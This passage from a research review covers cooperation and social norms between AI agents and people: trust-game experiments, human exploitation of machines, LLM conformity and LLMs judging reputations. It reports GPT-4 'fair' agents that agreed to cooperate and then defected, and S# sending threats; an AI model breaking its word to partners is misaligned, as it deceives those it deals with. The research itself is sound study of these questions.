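The model may have learned an even simpler rule, which is to always choose the lower-numbered move. The cooperative move had the lower number in both the main training runs and this test, so that rule would have led to the same play. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original two labels, the models' behaviour changed, which shows that what they had learned was partly tied to the labels. A stronger test would assign the labels at random in every game.

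Training on written moral dilemmas gave a different pattern, with outcome-based ethics carrying over to new dilemmas better than rule-based ethics. *MoralReason* (2025) measured how well a model's decisions matched a chosen moral theory on dilemmas unlike those in its training. The score rose from about 0.21 to 0.96 for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their outcomes, but only to 0.66 for rule-based ethics. Whether a moral motive generalises therefore seems to depend on the training task as well as the theory.

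Designers can also train an agent on examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish agent and a moral agent would each do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tunes GPT-4o on those choices.

### Which norms a language model brings with it

In all these studies, somebody decided what the agent would care about. Anagnou and Salge object that in the experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, and in other games for language models, the experimenter supplies the stakes, meaning whatever an agent acts as if it cares about. The results therefore don't show which norms a model already had before the game.

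Real tasks seldom come with a score. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent whose firm tells it to "get a good deal", but which also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Its training largely determines how it weighs these two aims. They call stakes that a model acquires in training "emulated", because the model behaves as though something mattered to it but lacks the needs that make it matter to people.

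Conformity is their best-documented case. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025), language models often gave up a correct answer after reading that other participants had unanimously chosen a wrong one. Because the models might have treated the majority as evidence, Bito and colleagues (2026) used questions with no correct answer. Models conformed more when their votes were public, when their votes would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the others. Five of the six models tested showed this kind of conformity, although the prompts offered no points for agreeing.

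The model's behavior in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is still not a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition, which has three parts. Agents must behave in a regular way, they must maintain that regularity by affecting one another's stakes, and different groups in similar conditions must be able to settle on different regularities. The experiment doesn't meet the second condition because the other participants were only lines of text and could not reward or punish the model.

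The third part excludes behaviour that competition forces on everyone. High-frequency traders, for instance, all invest in speed because the fastest takes the profit. They influence one another constantly, but no group of traders could settle on being slow.

To find out what stakes a model brings to an interaction, Anagnou and Salge propose comparing its behaviour under explicit payoffs with its behaviour when the prompt leaves it to judge what matters. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would show which stage of training a stake came from. Both comparisons would then have to be repeated in groups whose members can reward and punish one another.

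### Telling a held norm from a predicted penalty

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute defines normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular conduct and adjust future actions. An agent could have this ability and still treat a norm as only a list of penalties. To distinguish such an agent from one that holds the norm, *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how strongly compliance depends on external reward. Suppose two agents each return 95% of services while refusals carry a penalty. If the penalty is removed and one still returns 90% while the other returns 10%, the first agent's compliance depends much less on the penalty.

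Exempting A alone from sanctions would be a better test than ending them for everyone. If all sanctions ended, other agents might start to refuse, and once the group no longer seemed to share the norm, A might drop it too, even if A had held it before. In the better test, A would know that the rule still applied to it, that nobody would penalise it, and that future partners would never hear of a refusal. Without this last condition, A might comply just to protect its reputation.

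A would also need time to learn that the threat is gone. In the empty room, Köster and colleagues' agents avoided forbidden berries without any threat, but they had no chance to discover this during the test. An agent that learns from reward should therefore keep training while exempt and occasionally try refusing. If it has no motive beyond its payoff, its compliance should then fade.

A language model may also return services because its original training made it helpful, rather than because it has adopted its society's norm. To tell these apart, a researcher could place copies of one model in two societies with opposite arbitrary rules, such as serving the oldest request first or the newest first. If each copy kept following its own society's rule after its exemption, it would have acquired that rule there. If both served the oldest request first, the habit probably came from training.

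Finally, the researcher could increase how much an agent saves by refusing to return a service. Tennant and colleagues trained some models with a reward equal to their own points minus a penalty of 3 for defecting against a cooperator. In a single round of the donation game, an agent with that reward returns a service if refusing would save it less than 3 points and refuses if it would save more. The saving at which it switches measures how much weight it gives the norm. An exempt agent that had only been predicting penalties would refuse for any saving.

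## Cooperation between people and machines

A program that returns every service a person does for it may still get less back than another person would. Researchers have tested this with the games they use to study exchange between people, telling some participants that their partner is a machine and not telling others.

### A learning algorithm that can talk

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could cooperate with both people and other programs. They compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player games of 100 to 50,000 rounds. Generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift worked well in the prisoner's dilemma, but not consistently across the wider set of games. Only one algorithm, S++, did well on all six measures of success at every game length.

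S++ switches among ready-made strategies, which Crandall and colleagues call experts:

1. It computes a set of experts from the game's payoffs. Some pursue a joint plan and punish a partner that departs from it. Others include a cautious strategy that limits losses and a simple learner.
2. It estimates the highest payoff each expert could bring. It sets aside any expert that falls short of its aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable.
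3. It follows one of the remaining experts for *m* rounds.
4. It updates its aspiration level *α* and returns to step 2.

The update is

new *α* = *λᵐα* + (1 − *λᵐ*)*R*

where *R* is the average payoff over the last *m* rounds and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, *α* is 3 and *λᵐ* is 0.9. After *m* rounds of mutual defection, *α* drops to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A partner that keeps defecting gradually lowers the payoff S++ will settle for.

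S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but it reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds across four games. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other either.

Crandall and colleagues then added cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. In the new version, S#, each expert has messages that describe its plan, such as a proposal to cooperate or a threat. S# also favours experts whose plans match its partner's latest proposal. Over three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, through a screen that hid whether their partner was a person or a machine. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

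Two copies of S# did even better, which Crandall and colleagues attribute to two habits. S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established, and it usually did what it had announced, while many human participants broke off a profitable arrangement or went back on their word. The researchers estimate that pairs of people with both habits would have cooperated almost as much as pairs of machines.

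S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. Even so, participants judged it to be human about as often as they did real people. Messages matter mainly when its partner is human. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, when S# can't send messages, it often fails to establish cooperation with people but does much better with machines like itself.

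### The cost of disclosure

Because the screen hid the partner's identity, these results don't show whether people would cooperate with something they knew to be a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated what the partner was from what participants believed it was. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++, which could not talk. About half of each group got a true description of their partner and the rest got a false one.

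People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. The bots elicited more cooperation mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with bots stayed steady. But participants who believed they were playing a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which eliminated the bots' advantage.

Labelling a partner as a bot made no detectable difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a partner labelled as a bot, whether it had just cooperated or defected, so a reluctance to return favours does not fully explain the difference.

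Part of the ten-point drop may come from the algorithm's response. When people knew that S++ was a machine, they defected more, so it lowered its aspiration level further, which made it less likely to work towards mutual cooperation. The drop might have been smaller with a machine that adjusted less to defection.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 people that, according to the data, they would do better by treating the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved much like those who were not given this advice.

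Hiding a bot's identity would preserve its advantage, but a bot can't ask a person's permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree in advance on a general policy allowing this. Such a policy could harm dealings between people, because someone who suspects that any partner might be a bot may treat human partners worse.

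### Exploiting a partner that cooperates

People might cooperate less with machines because they don't trust them or because they are more willing to take advantage of them. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) designed nine experiments to tell these motives apart.

In their trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or hand the decision to the second player. The second can then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. A second player who takes the 100 can't be acting out of distrust, since the first player has already cooperated. The table shows how often people cooperated in this and other one-round games:

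| Game | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | 43% | 22% |

Before learning what their partner had done, 79% of second players expected a human to cooperate and 83% expected an AI to. Yet most second players took the 100 points from the AI.

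The stag hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 50 instead of 100, but the partner gets 0. Most people still cooperated, and the small difference in cooperation between human and AI partners could be due to chance. People took advantage of machines when they gained from it, not just to beat them.

In the reciprocity game, the partner has already taken a risk to give the other player a better choice, though it could gain nothing itself. Only 22% of people reciprocated when the partner was an AI. Those who exploited the AI reported much less guilt than those who exploited a person.

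The evidence is strongest in the trust game, where the gap is far too large to be chance. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are statistically significant in one-sided tests, but two-sided p-values would be just above the usual 5% limit. When Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the trust game, but the effect in chicken was weaker.

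Karpus and colleagues warn that people may find it easier to exploit AI if companies and lawmakers advertise it as always benevolent. This is a problem for designers who want machines to be dependably kind.

Differences in how people think about machines and other people may explain some of this. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* summarises several brain-imaging studies. In one, a region involved in working out other people's thoughts was active when participants played rock-paper-scissors against a human, but not against a machine. However, the machine followed a rule the participants knew, so there was little to work out. In another study, unfair offers from people produced more activity in a region linked to negative emotion than unfair offers from machines did.

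### Japan and the United States

The habit of exploiting machines varies by country. For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of 604 Americans from the earlier experiments.

| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
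|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

People in Japan who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while people in the United States who had done so averaged 0.7. The Japanese participants felt roughly as bad about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a person.

The abstract's claim that exploitation was absent in Japan is too strong. Second players there cooperated ten points less with AIs than with humans. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an overall difference of the size it observed, so failing to detect one is weak evidence that none exists. There is better evidence that exploitation was weaker in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

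The cause is also uncertain. Karpus and colleagues mention survey evidence that people in Japan are more likely to believe that robots can have emotions, but call this explanation speculative. Participants reported their guilt after playing, so their reports can't establish that guilt restrained them while they played. The two samples also came from different online labour markets at different times.

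### Norms in a mixed group

Among people, norms and sanctions restrain those who feel no guilt. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, tested whether they also protect machines, in five studies with 7,917 people. Their small society has four roles:

- A Helper starts with money and can share it equally with a Beneficiary, who has none.
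- A Punisher sees what the Helper does. If the Helper keeps everything, the Punisher can give up a quarter of its own money to make the Helper lose half.
- A Trustor learns what the Helper or the Punisher did, and decides how much money to send that player. The amount triples on the way, and the recipient chooses how much to return.

People always played the Trustor, while bots could fill any of the other roles. The table shows what happened when all the players were human, and when only the Beneficiary was a bot:

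| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Trust in a Helper who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Trust in a Helper who kept everything | 14% | 27% |
| Punishers who punished a selfish Helper | 48% | 27% |
| Extra trust earned by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

When a Helper kept money from a bot rather than a person, fewer Punishers responded and Trustors were more forgiving. Punishers had less reason to act because defending a bot earned them little trust.

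Punishment alone would not have made sharing profitable, whether the Beneficiary was a human or a bot. Sharing costs a Helper half its money. Keeping everything carries an expected loss of 24% with a human Beneficiary (a 48% chance of losing half) and 13.5% with a bot. Helpers who shared must therefore also have been motivated by trust or principle. When asked to explain their decisions, 47% of participants in the all-human society mentioned principles such as morality, compared with 21% when the Beneficiary was a bot.

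Bots did much better in the other roles. People punished selfish bots 42% of the time and selfish humans 48% of the time. A bot that punished a selfish human earned 19 points of extra trust, compared with 21 for a human punisher. Neither difference was statistically detectable. However, a bot that shared earned 45 points of extra trust, compared with 54 for a human who shared. People in this society therefore held machines to the norm and accepted them as enforcers, but were less willing to enforce it on a machine's behalf.

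Makovi and colleagues suspected that people were unsure what others considered right in a mixed group. In a third study, Trustors who believed that more people agreed on a norm gave more extra trust to those who followed it. In two further experiments, Trustors learned how many participants thought one should help. Under certain conditions, this reduced the difference in how they treated bots and humans.

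Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues appealed to self-interest without success. Telling people what others approve of may work better because it creates one of the expectations a social norm depends on, but the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

### A language model that sometimes breaks its word

Language-model agents can talk freely, while S# had to choose from a fixed list of messages. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. The partners exchanged two messages each before choosing. Some students played with other students and some with agents running on GPT-4, which was already an old model when the study appeared.

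Each agent had one of three personas. A cooperative agent tried to get the best joint result, a selfish agent cared only about its own payoff, and a fair agent balanced the two while slightly favouring itself. The instructions never specified which move an agent should make or whether it should keep a promise.

When students knew that their partners were machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as students cooperated with one another. They cooperated significantly less with both selfish and cooperative agents. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, and participants rated them as more trustworthy than human partners, but people took advantage of their reliability, as they had in the trust game.

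Fair agents occasionally agreed to cooperate and then defected. People who read the agents' reasoning found that they usually did this to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues suggest that these defections made the agents seem more like people, who cooperate willingly but not unconditionally. Students who met fair agents also gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated. Across the experiment, a student's own cooperation was more closely related to this estimate than to any other belief the researchers measured.

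The experiment doesn't show that the broken promises helped, because the personas also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned. Wang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. A better test would keep the fair agent's messages the same and vary only how often it broke its word. Even if the broken promises did help, few firms would want an agent that deceives suppliers. An agent could set limits honestly by saying beforehand that it will refuse partners with a record of defecting, but the experiment didn't test such an agent.

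The cooperative agents wrote clearer messages than the fair ones but still got less cooperation, so fluent conversation was not enough to secure it. A model deployed without a persona may behave more like the cooperative agent. Most of the models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, for instance, cooperated more than people did.

### Who loses when a machine is fined

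A fine discourages people because they would rather keep the money. Makovi and colleagues asked 299 people whether this was also true of bots. Agreement that bots feel a need or desire for money averaged 26 on a 100-point scale, compared with 83 for humans. Agreement that bots behave as if they prefer to have money averaged 65, because participants thought bots were programmed to act that way.

A fine can change a machine's behavior only if the loss affects its later decisions. This happens with S++ because a fine lowers the average payoff that the algorithm uses to update its aspiration level. A language model usually stays the same between tasks, so a fine won't affect how it acts next time unless someone tells it about the fine or trains it further.

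However, the owner can change the instructions, switch to another model or withdraw the agent. Suppose a purchasing agent saves its owner $100 a month by never returning favours, and somebody catches it one month in four. Fining the owner more than $400 each time would make the practice unprofitable, even if the agent never learned of the fine.

Making owners pay for their agents' misconduct has drawbacks. An owner may not have foreseen what the agent would do, particularly if the fault lies in the model's training. It would make sense for the developer to bear part of the penalty in that case, since it is better able to correct the model. An owner that profits heavily from misconduct may also treat fines as a running cost, so the rules would need a stronger sanction, such as suspending the agent.

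People may also treat a machine better when it has a visible owner. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that more than 160 earlier studies differed widely in who received the machine's winnings and what participants knew about it. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants showed substantially more consideration and reciprocity towards a machine when they knew a human would receive its payoff than when they knew nobody would. Some apparent prejudice against machines may therefore be a reasonable judgement that taking money from them hurts no one.

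The human beneficiary may have to be a particular person. In a 2021 follow-up experiment by Karpus and colleagues, the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game. A purchasing agent's owner is usually a firm, so naming the owner may have less effect than von Schenk and colleagues' result suggests.

### From small games to markets and workplaces

A second player who exploited an AI in the American trust game gained 30 points, worth 60 cents. The players were anonymous and would not meet again. A supplier who cheats a firm's purchasing agent may lose a valuable contract, face a lawsuit or damage its reputation, which would discourage exploitation. But the supplier may also gain thousands of dollars. We can't tell from the games whether these risks or the larger gain would matter more.

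The findings do support the narrower conclusion that many people, at least in the United States, treat a cooperative machine worse than a cooperative person when only conscience restrains them. How often this happens in trade depends on how much else restrains them.

Traffic may be closer to the games, because drivers rarely meet again and can't easily punish one another. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that human drivers are more likely to deny self-driving cars the right of way at junctions. Karpus and colleagues (2025) predict that driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York if their results hold on the road. They base this prediction on two online games rather than on observations of drivers.

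Commercial success stories often report gains in speed or productivity, which don't measure cooperation. Wang and colleagues mention AI agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers and close deals in days instead of weeks or months, and coding assistants that raised the productivity of JPMorgan engineers by up to 20%. The speed of a deal doesn't show whether either party treated the other fairly. A coding assistant and its user have no conflicting interests, so their work together isn't a social dilemma.

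A field experiment could come closer to an answer. A firm could place similar orders with many suppliers, tell a random half that the buyer is a program, and compare prices, late deliveries and willingness to correct mistakes. Repeating the experiment with a named employee who bears the losses would test von Schenk and colleagues' result with real money at stake.

### Language models as judges of people

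Machines can also affect how people treat one another. If people ask a language model whether somebody behaved well, its answers may shape reputations and so determine who gets help. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) examines the possible consequences.

Pires and colleagues described people who had helped or refused to help someone with a good or bad reputation, and asked 21 language models to call each of these people "good" or "bad". The 43,200 descriptions varied the names, the wording and the kind of help. From the answers, the researchers calculated the probability that each model approved of each of four actions: helping a good recipient, refusing a good one, helping a bad one and refusing a bad one.

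They then put these probabilities into a simulation of 100 people playing the donation game. Each simulated person always gave, never gave, or gave only to those in good standing, and tended to copy strategies that earned more. Everyone judged donors by the language model's norm.

Nearly all the models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. They disagreed about bad recipients. The table shows four simple norms and the share of meetings that ended in help when everyone shared the same opinion of each person and the benefit was five times the cost:

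| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Meetings that end in help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer or larger ones were often closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B, the only one close to stern judging, produced the most cooperation when everybody shared opinions but almost none when people kept separate opinions, because disagreements spread under that norm. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both cases. A model that works well with a central record of reputations may therefore do badly without one.

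Instructions didn't reliably improve the norms. When Pires and colleagues told the models they tested that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. That helps when opinions are private, but when opinions are shared it would reduce cooperation in a population whose model had started near simple standing. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, called everybody bad when asked to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, including people who had helped someone in good standing.

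Verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background that names suggested, and even more with the situation, so two people could do the same thing and get different reputations.

The simulation involved no humans, and it assumes that everyone consults the same model and fully accepts its verdict. People who know the people being judged might often ignore the advice. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and norms differed sharply even between models from the same developer, so the ranking probably doesn't apply to current ones. Developers can use the study's method to test each new model before people rely on it to judge others.

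A machine can influence a group by taking part in it as well as by judging its members. Karpus and colleagues (2021) cite two studies by Shirado and Christakis (2017, 2020) in which a few bots among human players helped the people coordinate and cooperate with one another, which doesn't require anyone to be generous to the bots. They also describe an experiment by Whiting and colleagues (2021) in which an undisguised talking robot achieved more efficient cooperation with people than people achieved among themselves, although people still cooperated less with it than with each other.

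### One purchasing agent, two moral codes

In these experiments, everyone in a group faced the same rules, but real groups often have different ones. Costa argued in 2016 that an isolated agent society can develop its moral system undisturbed, but one placed among people has to take their views into account. If it acts as an intermediary between human groups, it also has to consider that each group presents its own morality as objectively true.

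Suppose a purchasing agent buys paper for a traders' association and a city council. The association's norms require its buyers to return a favour when asked, while the council forbids its buyers to let a favour affect an order. During a shortage, a supplier delivers to both a week early at no extra charge. It later asks both for their next order, at a price of $10,200. The cheapest supplier would charge $10,000.

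If the two groups order separately, the agent can follow each group's norm for that group's half. But if it places one joint order to get a bulk discount, choosing the supplier that did the favour is obligatory under one norm and forbidden under the other. Suppose splitting the order adds $300 to the price of each half. The choices are:

| Choice | Association's norm | Council's norm | Total cost |
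|---|---|---|---|
| Joint order from the helpful supplier | kept | broken | $10,200 |
| Joint order from the cheapest supplier | broken | kept | $10,000 |
| Separate orders | kept | kept | $10,700 |
| Joint order from the cheapest supplier, with the association paying the helpful one $200 | kept, if the supplier accepts | kept | $10,200 |

The last choice satisfies both groups and costs less than separate orders, and only the association pays to meet the obligation it feels. An agent can find this choice only if it has recorded both norms and which group holds each. It should therefore record the first choice as "forbidden by the council", not just as "wrong". If the supplier refuses the $200 and insists on an order, the agent has to split the order or ask representatives of both groups to decide.

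If several agents share this work, none of them may know enough to detect the conflict alone. One might handle orders and know the council's rule, while another handles deliveries and knows about the favour and the association's rule. Costa describes this with a term from distributed computing, "implicit knowledge", which means whatever an observer could deduce by pooling what a group's members know. To prevent the conflict, somebody has to decide which facts the agents must pass on to one another.

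Such decisions are part of moral design, Costa's term for building ways to handle moral contradictions into an agent society. It covers the society's norms and the flow of information between agents. Costa adds that designers must decide the content of the norms, design the agents to match, and connect moral models with legal ones. If the council's ban is a law, for example, the agent can't weigh it against the association's custom as if they had equal authority.

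An agent that runs on a language model may judge the supplier by moral standards that differ from both groups' rules. Given the variation that Pires and colleagues found, replacing the model could change the agent's judgment even if neither group changed its rules. The designer should therefore test each new model on cases like this one before the agent uses it to place orders.

Telling suppliers about both norms in advance would avoid some of these conflicts. Suppliers could then decide whether to deliver early for free, knowing that only the association would return the favour.
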